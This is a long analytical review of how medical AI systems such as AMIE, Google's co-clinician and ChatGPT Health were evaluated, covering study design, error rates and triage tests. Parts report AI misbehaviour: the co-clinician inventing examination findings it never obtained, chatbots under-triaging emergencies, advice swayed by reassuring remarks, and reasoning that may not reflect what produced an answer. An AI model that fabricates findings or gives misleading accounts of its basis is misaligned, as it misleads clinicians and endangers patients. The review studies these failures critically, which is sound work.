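Nagda and colleagues tested the agents separately on 500 short scenes, partly acted and partly cut from public videos of real patients, with a language model as grader. The Talker alone scored 42%. Adding the Perception agent raised the score to 58%, and the complete system reached 59%. Some scores were far below the average: 3% for nystagmus (flickering eye movements), 24% for tremor and 29% for reading mood. Tremor or low mood might be almost the only sign visible on camera in a patient with early Parkinson's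 disease or depression.

### The April 2026 study

Google released the co-clinician study on 30 April 2026. Physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and at Stanford wrote 20 outpatient cases in which seeing or hearing the patient mattered. Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, played the patients. Each case went to the co-clinician, the co-clinician without its Planner, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime and one of three primary care physicians. A second resident repeated ten of the cases, so each of the three AI systems had 30 encounters and the physicians together had 30, for a total of 120. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

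In one of the scripted cases that the physicians and the systems faced, a 32-year-old construction worker complains of upper back pain. He admits only if pressed that lifting his arm makes it worse. He actually has a torn shoulder tendon, and to find it the clinician has to get him to hold his arm out as if emptying a can and see that he can't resist pressure. The checklist gives points for distinguishing spine pain from shoulder pain, doing the arm test, sending him home rather than to hospital, and asking about chest pain and heart disease, because a heart attack can also cause back pain.

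The physicians earned 85% of checklist points overall, against 69% for the co-clinician and 35% for GPT-Realtime, which can't take in continuous video and had to request still frames. The physicians scored 87% on red flags to the co-clinician's 67%, and 73% on physical examination to its 51%. Both scored 92% on triage. The co-clinician's worst result was on a more general rating scale, where it scored 39% for asking about past illnesses, against the physicians' 93%. Shah and colleagues call it statistically non-inferior in communication, where it scored 75% to the physicians' 92%, but 30 encounters a side are too few to dismiss a gap of that size.

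Karthikesalingam and colleagues describe the result more favorably, saying that the AI performed at or above the physicians' level in 68 of 140 assessed areas (seven checklist parts for each of 20 cases). Those 68 areas include 19 in which the co-clinician did better and 49 ties. The physicians did better in the other 72. The scoring makes ties likely. In the shoulder case, four of the seven parts contain a single item worth two points, so any two adequate performances tie. The count of 19 wins against 72 is a better summary of the study than the 68.

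The recordings show how the co-clinician lost points. In the depression case, it did not screen properly for self-harm. In the unstable angina case, where the heart muscle is short of blood, it correctly insisted on the emergency room but wouldn't name the tests the patient needed there. It told the patient with myasthenia to follow its finger, even though it has no finger. It also did some things that no text system could. For example, it watched a patient use an inhaler, noticed that he hadn't shaken it and was holding it too far from his mouth, and coached him until he got it right.

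The co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had obtained, including the sounds a doctor would hear through a stethoscope, which is more worrying than missing points. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and attribute it to the way language models produce what usually comes next, which in a story about pneumonia is usually crackles in the chest. They recommend that such systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. Without those labels, a doctor reading the summary cannot tell that the chest was never examined.

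The co-clinician also stayed fluent throughout, even when it left out important questions. The physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about the condition. A patient can notice when a doctor hesitates, but can't tell from the co-clinician's manner that it may be missing something.

### The August 2026 study

A study four months later had the opposite result. Nagda and colleagues recruited 30 primary care physicians, ten to hold consultations and 20 to rate them. Fifteen professional patient actors played 100 cases, presenting each case to AMIE (Video), to the text version of AMIE and to a physician on video. The cases covered the heart and lungs, the abdomen, the head and throat, nerves and mental health, and muscles and joints. Alphabet funded this study too.

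AMIE (Video) scored 83% overall on 20-point case checklists, while the physicians scored 68%. The largest difference was in perception and examination, where AMIE earned 74% of the points and the physicians earned 47%. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. It included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 98% of cases, compared with 90% for the physicians, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about nine minutes for both.

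| Share of checklist points | Physicians, April | Co-clinician, April | Physicians, August | AMIE (Video), August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 93% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Perception and examination | 73% | 51% | 47% | 74% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 75% | 76% | 90% |
| Treatment | 88% | 69% | 67% | 79% |
| Communication | 92% | 75% | 68% | 85% |
| Red flags | 87% | 67% | – | – |
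| Triage | 92% | 92% | – | – |
| Overall | 85% | 69% | 68% | 83% |

The patient actors favored AMIE less strongly than the physician raters did. They rated it higher than the doctors for assessing and explaining their condition. On the other questions, including empathy, the differences were too small to rule out chance, with the doctors slightly ahead on building partnership and taking an interest in the person. In interviews, some actors said that AMIE never rushed them and that its empathy was more consistent than the doctors'. Others found its silences awkward and wondered whether it was still there.

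### Why the verdicts differ

Between the two studies, the AI's overall score rose by 14 points and the physicians' score fell by 17. The exact figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different checklists. But American doctors did not become less skilled between spring and summer, so at least half of the reversal seems to come from something other than improvement in the AI.

The system did improve. AMIE (Video) runs on newer Gemini models, has an agent devoted to perception and answers about eight times faster. Nagda and colleagues also ran it on the 20 cases from April, and it scored 87%. This is weak evidence, because language models played the patient and did the grading, and the developers had used those same cases to tune the system. Still, at least some of the improvement is probably real.

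The April study used three physicians, all board-certified academics at the two hospitals whose staff had written the cases, so they probably shared the case writers' idea of a good video examination. The August study used ten others, who averaged four and a half years' experience since residency. Nagda and colleagues observed that these ten tended to ask about symptoms rather than have the patient perform movements, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. A doctor who plans to see the patient in person the next day may be right to skip the webcam examination. Nagda and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that the extra manoeuvres are worth the patient's time and effort. There is reason to doubt that they are, because the text version of AMIE diagnosed about as accurately as the video version but scored far lower on perception and examination.

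Scoring probably favored the physicians in April and AMIE in August. In April the residents who played the patients also marked the consultations, and they knew when they were talking to a physician. They came from the same two hospitals as the physicians, so some may have been grading senior colleagues. In August independent physicians marked recordings without being told which were AMIE's. That is a much better method, although AMIE's synthetic voice identifies it. The August raters also saw a form with diagnoses and a plan, which each side completed after the call. AMIE generated several drafts of its form and merged them, so some of its lead in diagnosis and treatment may come from how well it filled in the form.

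The August checklist counts red flags under history taking and does not score them separately, so it does not directly retest the clearest weakness found in April, which was also the one most likely to hurt somebody. The raters' comments mention particular cases in which AMIE (Video) failed to advise the patient about warning signs, and note that it missed a patient moving the wrong knee. Results on invented findings were somewhat better. Raters judged that AMIE avoided making things up in 93% of consultations, the same share as for the physicians. But they answered a single yes-or-no question about each whole consultation, and could easily have missed one fabricated finding.

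Physicians in the August study didn't have to use the unfamiliar text chat of earlier AMIE studies. In a 20-case pilot graded by a language model, physicians scored 56% by text, 67% by voice and 69% by video, while AMIE scored 72%, 74% and 80%. Physicians scored 13 points lower by text than by video, and AMIE eight points lower, so the text studies probably overstated AMIE's advantage, though not by enough to account for its whole lead. The physicians in August still had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face, and this probably made it harder for them to build rapport.

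The studies suggest that a 2026 system can conduct a competent video consultation with a cooperative adult, roughly as well as an ordinary primary care doctor under the same unusual conditions, but they don't show that it outperforms a good doctor. Researchers could test this by giving the August system and the April physicians the same new cases and having the August raters assess both, with a separate score for red flags.

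### Managing a disease over several visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each spread over three text chats. At each visit the patient actor reported something new, such as a test result or a drug that hadn't worked, and AMIE or the physician had to adjust the management plan.

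AMIE used two agents for this, an arrangement that later served as a model for the Planner in the video system. One agent talks to the patient, while the other works more slowly, reading the relevant parts of clinical guidelines and drafting a management plan that cites them. The long context window of Google's Gemini models lets this second agent read hundreds of pages of guidance at once instead of relying on what it learned in training.

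Specialist physicians judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the doctors' overall. They rated its choice of tests and treatments as more precise and its plans as closer to the guidelines. Precision matters when a patient has to act on a plan, because an instruction like "start treatment" leaves out the drug and the dose.

The case writers built the scenarios around British guidelines, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and *BMJ Best Practice*, so a system that reads guidelines should do well on them. Many patients in real clinics have three or four diseases, and the guideline for one may recommend a drug that the guideline for another forbids. Doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as when a patient can't afford the drug or has already stopped taking it twice. A scoring system that rewards agreement with guidelines will tend to penalize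 these departures.

The physicians again consulted by text. The August pilot suggests that this may matter less for treatment than for history taking and examination. Physicians' treatment scores there fell from 68% by video to 54% by text, while their examination scores fell from 55% to 26%. But a 14-point drop is still substantial for a study whose main finding is that AMIE did at least as well as the physicians.

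### What actors can and can't show

An actor can present the same sore shoulder to four clinicians in a week. The researchers know the right answer, and nobody is harmed if a clinician misses it. Actors are therefore useful for comparing systems and for catching blunders such as the finger that isn't there. Researchers caught the invented stethoscope findings by reviewing recordings of cases whose details they already knew.

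Actors can't reproduce some of the signs a clinician needs to see, such as jaundice or a rash. Nagda and colleagues therefore excluded skin disease, along with children, pregnancy and intimate examinations. Their actors were aged 20 to 75, but the team had trouble recruiting older ones, and older people with several illnesses, poor hearing or a failing memory are a large part of primary care. Everyone in the April study used a laptop in a quiet room.

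As in SDBench, illness is heavily overrepresented among the cases. Every patient in the April study had a disease. In the August study, two cases in each of the five areas involved a complaint that had already cleared up. This is an improvement, but an ordinary clinic sees a far larger share of harmless complaints, so both studies provide little evidence about false alarms.

Actors aren't worried about their own health, which affects how they rate a conversation. Shah and colleagues report that real patients in AMIE's clinic study rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. The largest difference may be in what patients say. An actor follows a script that specifies what to reveal and when, and gives clear answers to clear questions. The April actors were doctors, who understood what each examination was for and probably described their symptoms in medical terms.

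*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment from the University of Oxford, shows what can happen without that training. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

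The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people with no assigned model.

In the transcripts, participants often left out details that were on the page in front of them. The models often mentioned the right condition along with several wrong ones, and participants couldn't tell which to believe. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

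This result doesn't overturn the AMIE studies. The three models date from 2024, and none was instructed to conduct a medical interview, whereas AMIE was designed to ask about what patients leave out. A system that asks good questions should recover a good part of the loss. The participants were also playing patients, as actors do, and someone with real chest pain may be more forthcoming than someone reading about it. But the experiment does show that a model's success when tested alone doesn't guarantee that people using it will get the right answer, since the success rate was sixty percentage points lower when people used the models.

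People may also tell a machine less. Nagda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reis and colleagues in which people who believed they were dealing with a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were dealing with a physician. An actor with a script says the same thing to both, so a study with actors can't detect this difference.

Developers increasingly use a third kind of patient, one simulated by a language model. Nagda and colleagues used such patients to develop AMIE (Video), and they suggest training future versions on simulated encounters from start to finish. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users, who did better than the human participants and whose results didn't predict where the humans would go wrong. A system that learns to interview from simulated patients may get little practice with people who don't answer its questions directly.

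## Wrong advice, missing advice and how often they occur

A clinical error is advice, or missing advice, that could leave a patient worse off than good care would have. A friendly and factually correct answer can be a grave error if it doesn't mention an ambulance when the patient needs one. A misspelt drug name that every pharmacist would recognise barely counts as an error.

An error of commission is wrong or harmful advice. Suppose the retired joiner keeps getting urinary infections, and a co-clinician suggests daily nitrofurantoin to prevent them. Long-term use of this antibiotic can scar the lungs. An error of omission is a necessary piece of advice, question or warning that the system leaves out. If the joiner were already taking nitrofurantoin, a plan that included the right scans and breathing tests but didn't mention the drug would contain no false statement, yet the drug could keep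 damaging his lungs. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what should have been there.

Severity is how badly an error could hurt someone, and frequency is how often it happens. A chatbot might send people with colds to the doctor every day, which is a mild error, and once in 10,000 conversations tell someone having a heart attack to lie down, which is a severe one. An average accuracy score doesn't measure severity, so it can rise while the worst errors continue.

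OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give the public health advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 480 of its responses to written cases that each had one correct level of care. The tool chose that level in 318 responses (66%). It recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about minor complaints, and too little care in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies. Correcting only the 83 overcautious responses would raise accuracy to 84% but leave all 33 errors about emergencies in place.

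### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) introduced NOHARM, a benchmark that measures potential harm instead of correct answers. Most of the researchers work at Stanford or Harvard. The 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. Physicians altered identifying details and sometimes added missing information, but they kept the doctor's original question and much of the uncertainty.

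For each case, the researchers had eight language models suggest both good and bad actions. They condensed the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an option rated 7 or more, which the doctor should do, is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less, which the doctor should not do, is an error of commission. The harm from an error is severe for options rated 9 or 1, moderate for 8 or 2, and mild for 7 or 3, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

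In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs.

Language models grade the answers by picking out each recommended action and matching it to the list. On 1,410 labels, they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect). The fixed list probably helps agreement a lot. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which AI judges that gave answers an absolute score hardly agreed (0.04 on a similar scale).

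In the revised version, answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The figure was 37% for a reference program that recommends nothing, so every system was safer than inaction. This is a weak test, because a doctor had already decided in each case that the patient needed a specialist's advice. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates are not the share of real patients who would come to harm, because the cases are harder than most and the calculation assumes that a doctor would follow the answer as if it were complete.

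Omissions made up about half of all harmful errors in the first version and 77% of the severe ones, and the revision put their share above 80%. Part of this high share comes from the test itself. A program that chose actions at random made 64% of its severe errors by omission because of the mix of options. The grader also often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. The models still omitted more than the random program did, and the best models led mostly because they left out fewer tests and follow-up steps.

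Scores on other benchmarks predict these results poorly. In the first version, safety correlated with only two of the general AI benchmarks the researchers tried, at 0.61 and 0.64, so neither explains more than about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the medical licensing exam.

General-purpose models did best when researchers asked them for a complete plan, while clinical tools that look up medical references didn't need to be asked. Patients and hurried doctors probably won't ask for one. A second model can also check the first one's answer, but this improved answers dependably only when the final reviewer was a strong model. A model from a different company reviewed answers better than the original model did.

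### Google DeepMind's test with 98 questions

Google DeepMind adapted NOHARM to test its co-clinician as a reference tool for doctors. Physicians refined 98 primary care questions and set out what a good answer to each should contain. Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that the co-clinician made no critical error of commission or omission on 97 of the questions. They say it did better than two AI systems that physicians widely use.

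Physicians also compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, they preferred the co-clinician in 67 cases and an existing clinical AI tool in 26, with five ties. Against GPT-5.4 with web search, the count was 63 to 30, again with five ties. Both leads are too large to be due to chance. But a preference is weak evidence of safety, because an answer that leaves out a warning can be shorter and more pleasant to read.

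RxQA tests knowledge of medicines with 600 questions on active ingredients, interactions and doses, drawn from the drug directories of two countries. Google DeepMind used the openly available part, which comes from US data. The Decoder reports that the co-clinician scored 73.3% on multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.4 with search scored 72.7%, a difference of at most four questions. Primary care doctors scored 61.3% with reference books and 48.3% without. When the systems had to answer in their own words, as they would for a real doctor, the co-clinician's quality score was 95.0% and GPT-5.4's was 90.9%.

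The co-clinician got more than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong but made a critical error in only one of 98 answers. These results are compatible because RxQA counts all wrong answers equally, whether the mistake would cause a mild rash or cardiac arrest.

Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own system, and the benchmark it adapted, NOHARM, isn't entirely independent of the company. Wu is a paid consultant to Google DeepMind, and two of NOHARM's senior researchers, Goh and Rodman, declare consulting work there as visiting researchers. Rodman also worked on the co-clinician.

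### What one error in 98 can mean

One critical error in 98 questions is a rate of about 1%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.6%. At a true rate of 0.03%, a test of 98 questions would produce at least one error about one time in 40, and at 5.6% it would produce one error or none about as often. Over 100,000 consultations with one such question each, the observed rate would mean about 1,000 critical errors, with an interval of roughly 30 to 5,600.

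Even a perfect score would have left much doubt about the rate of critical errors. If each answer has a probability p of containing a critical error, the chance of seeing none in 98 answers is (1 − p)^98. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a perfect score would still be compatible with about 3,000 critical errors in 100,000 consultations. Dividing three by the number of questions gives roughly the same upper limit. By this rule, showing that critical errors occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions with no critical errors.

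The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes the 98 questions are a random sample of those doctors will ask, but physicians built them from hypothetical scenarios and then improved them. A real question may be full of abbreviations or omit that the patient has failing kidneys. If none of the 98 concerned doses for newborns, for example, they provide no information about errors in those doses. If the one error concerned a common question, the system might repeat it every day. A consultation may also involve several questions, which would raise the error rate per patient.

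Studies of real questions have found higher rates than Google DeepMind's 1%. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbots' responses to real patients' questions were unsafe. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's figure, because the models, criteria and people asking were all different, but it is a reason not to apply that figure to the public.

### Under-triage of emergencies

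Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from only two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case with and without test results, then tested each version with 16 combinations of other details, such as the patient's race. The tool under-triaged 33 of the 64 responses (52%), and 28 of those 33 were for the asthma attack. It never under-triaged in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta. The 52% rate therefore points to a narrower weakness in emergencies that look moderate but are getting worse, and it should not be used to estimate how many emergencies the tool would miss in general.

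OpenAI told the British medical magazine Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested a version of this objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The study's original prompt made the tool choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. They ran an asthma case on five models, 25 times per model with the letters and 25 times in free text. The correct answer was emergency care. With letters, GPT-5.2 recommended it four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

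This is strong evidence that a forced choice can produce failures, but it doesn't show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures, because the researchers couldn't access that product. When they gave GPT-5.2 the original study's exact prompts, including the answer letters, it chose emergency care in all 16 versions of each emergency. Something in ChatGPT Health, rather than the format alone, may therefore have caused its failures. Across the researchers' own 17 scenarios, plain messages from patients raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

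Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* by letting the models answer freely. In July 2026 they asked three public chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, and two respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. *Large language models for late-life depression* covers the answers that three chatbots, including China's Doubao, gave about depression in older people.

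| Test | System | Under-triage | Major safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 high-risk questions | 5 of all 150 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 | 9 of 150 |
| | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 150 |
| *Large language models for late-life depression* | ChatGPT | 9 of 90 answers at all risk levels | 5 of 90 |
| | Gemini | 14 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| | Doubao | 20 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

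These rates are far below 52%, but they are still high for conditions that can kill within hours. They are also imprecise, since four in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xiao and colleagues made a third of their questions high-risk, so ordinary users would meet fewer of these errors per question. An answer can also recommend the right level of care and still be incomplete. In the depression test, even the best chatbot gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 answers.

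### Irrelevant details, false premises and invented facts

Advice about a blood clot shouldn't change because of the patient's race or a passing remark about transport. To test whether an AI system's advice does change, researchers repeat a case with one detail altered and compare the answers. NOHARM has ten such variants of each case, and specialists confirmed that the extra details don't affect the right advice. When Wu and colleagues scored systems by their worst answer across the variants, clinical tools that look up references held up better than general models.

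ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a large gap. Its results are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. The results on suicide warnings were clearer. When a 27-year-old wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, the tool displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the same message also listed normal blood test results, which don't make such thoughts any less dangerous, the link appeared in none of the 16.

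Answers also vary when the same question is repeated. Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice, about ten days apart, and the clinical content was consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini and 85% with Grok. Researchers who run each version of a case only once may therefore mistake this variation for bias. Consistent answers can also be unsafe. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese cases, found that a model still under-triaged red flags with a setting that made its answers more reproducible.

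A false premise in the user's question is a different hazard. If someone asks which antibiotic works best for a cold, a safe answer has to correct the belief that antibiotics help, but a system trained to be agreeable may just name one. The ChatGPT Health study includes a milder test, in which the patient mentions that family or friends think the symptoms aren't serious. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the tool gave the remark too much weight.

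The interpretation is only partly convincing. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, whereas simple agreement with the family would push nearly all of them the same way. Most of the shifted answers were still acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. The experiment shows that a remark can change a close decision, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the tool would accept a plainly false statement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, was more sensitive to such remarks. With the original prompts, it recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma attack and 9 of 16 versions of ketoacidosis, and versions with a reassuring remark accounted for many of the failures.

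Invented facts are harder to count in these studies because the graders judged whole answers and didn't separate fabricated findings from bad decisions. Someone has to check each statement against the record or what the patient said to find inventions such as the co-clinician's chest sounds. Wu and colleagues also cite work in which models confidently described images they hadn't been given. Citations offer some protection, and Karthikesalingam and colleagues say their system checks its own citations, but a real article may not support the sentence that cites it. NOHARM doesn't score citations.

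### Why confidence and reasoning may not reveal an error

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot assigned a level of care and a confidence rating to 112 written psychiatric cases. The rating was "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which a chatbot under-triaged an emergency. Confidence ratings help a doctor only if answers with lower ratings are wrong more often. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a model doesn't produce its rating by inspecting its own workings, and that changing the prompt can change the rating.

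A visible chain of reasoning gives the reader more information, but it can mislead in several ways. ChatGPT Health's explanation for the asthma attack included the patient's slightly raised blood carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough. But it concluded that this didn't prove respiratory failure and recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor reading it closely could have caught that error, but the argument might well have reassured a frightened patient.

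Errors of omission may not be visible in a model's reasoning. If a model misses the possibility that a drug is causing the joiner's cough, the drug won't appear in its reasoning, and every written step may still be sound.

A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. With test results included, ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for white patients. These numbers are far too small to show that race made the difference. If it did, the explanations quoted in the study wouldn't have revealed it, because they mention reassuring potassium and creatinine levels. Only comparing the answers for the two groups could show such an effect. Reading the reasoning can therefore help someone find an error, but finding no error there is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

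### Human clinicians err too

Wu and colleagues respond to concern about AI errors by asking "compared with what?" Doctors also miss diagnoses and leave out necessary tests, and many patients wait a long time for a specialist or never see one. In the first version of NOHARM, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases with internet search and medical references but without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The gap between the best and weakest models was therefore larger than the gap between the physicians and either.

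The comparison probably favors the models slightly, because an experienced doctor may not bother to write down routine follow-up, and the strict grader counts that as an omission. It also provides little evidence about emergencies, because these were outpatient problems that could wait for a written reply. Ranji, one of NOHARM's researchers, thinks human clinicians are currently better at real-world triage.

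The triage tests don't show whether clinicians would have made fewer mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health got wrong, but they didn't give those cases to a comparison group of clinicians. A better test would give the same messages to nurses on a telephone advice line and have the same physicians mark both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

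Even if doctors and AI models made errors at the same rate, the errors would be distributed differently. Doctors miss different things, so one may notice what another missed. A model that thousands of clinics use can give the same wrong answer in all of them until somebody notices, although the developer can then correct it everywhere at once.

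## Benefit to real patients in clinic studies and trials

A patient benefits from an AI system if their health is better than it would have been without it. They might live longer, recover sooner, have less pain or avoid a hospital stay. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to the same patient without the system, so they have to compare groups of patients.

Most studies of clinical AI measure something that can be assessed more quickly than patients' health. Feasibility studies test whether a clinic can run the system, and surveys measure whether patients and doctors like it. In other studies, experts judge the decisions in the medical record. Their judgments are a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of health on the assumption that the two improve together.

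Suppose the retired joiner takes nitrofurantoin, and his doctor learns this from a co-clinician's summary. He finds the chat easy, she finds the summary useful, and she stops the drug, which is a better decision than continuing it. The co-clinician benefits him only if stopping the drug slows the scarring in his lungs and she wouldn't have noticed the drug without the summary. If the damage is already too far advanced, his health won't improve even though every other measure has.

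Surrogate outcomes, such as changes in doctors' decisions, are still useful because a tool for doctors that changes no decisions is unlikely to change anyone's health. But it is a mistake to report them as benefits to patients.

### The AMIE clinic study

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tested AMIE with real patients at one large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Alphabet paid for the study. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, released as a preprint in March and published in *The Lancet* in October. Brodeur also led the study of emergency records in *Science*.

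Patients with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who was then supposed to receive the transcript and a summary. Every participant in this single-arm study used AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE changed anybody's health.

The participants were a selected group. Triage staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants also had to be English-speaking adults who were already patients at the practice, had one main complaint and owned a laptop or desktop computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits in those months were by people over 60, but 51% of the participants were under 50.

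Of 140 patients who agreed by phone, 114 signed the consent form and started a chat, and 100 finished it. Of the 14 who didn't finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five had a system failure, and two revealed during the chat that their real concern was one the study excluded. Two of the 100 didn't have their appointment, one because her symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit. The analysis included the remaining 98.

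The physician watching each chat could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger, became distressed or asked to stop, or if the conversation might lead to clinical harm. No physician stopped a chat. None of the patients went on to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send someone there in time.

Sources differ on the number of smaller corrections. According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to patients three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the *Lancet* version, reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes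 those five as cases where supervisors added missing clinical information.

The hallucination is presumably the misdated operation, so the number of clarifications seems to have risen from two to five. The later count may include points that supervisors raised in the debriefing after each chat. If six separate chats needed a correction, the rate is about 6% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 13%). This rate is a better guide to how often AMIE needs help than the absence of safety stops. Most of the corrections again concerned omissions.

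#### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three hospital internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (75%) and in its top seven in 88 (90%). Most headlines cite the 90% figure, but a doctor given seven possibilities still has to do most of the diagnostic work. Two of the three internists scored AMIE's lists, and one of them, Rodman, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

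In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, sometimes for a complaint that went away by itself. The clinician may have read AMIE's list before the appointment, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis the researchers later scored it against. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. This is consistent with AMIE having influenced the clinicians, but simpler complaints would produce the same pattern.

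The researchers also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinic's PCPs, without telling them which were which. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the PCPs' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the PCPs had more information, since they could examine the patient and read the medical record. Many had also read AMIE's transcript, so the study compares AMIE alone with doctors who often had AMIE's help.

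To hide the source from raters, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a Gemini model rewrite the plans in a standard format. AMIE's lists were usually longer, and long lists can lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic, so the cut removed one of its likely faults from the comparison. The blinding also worked only partly. Raters made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

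Halfway through the study, after 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the research servers had become slow, expecting little loss of performance. The overall results therefore average two versions of AMIE. With about 50 patients each, a difference of 15 percentage points in top-1 accuracy between the versions could easily be due to chance, so the study can't confirm that the loss was small.

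#### What patients and doctors thought

The clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits, and for 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. Of the other 44 visits, they found it helpful in 33 (75%) and thought it might have changed what they did in 25 (57%). These published percentages therefore cover fewer than half of the visits. In interviews, the clinicians compared AMIE's notes to a third-year medical student's, and said that patients arrived better organised and that more of the visit could go to advice and treatment.

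One clinician rated AMIE's involvement as somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the clinician feared that mentioning lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis had made the patient anxious. A complete list of possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor but can frighten a patient waiting five days for the appointment.

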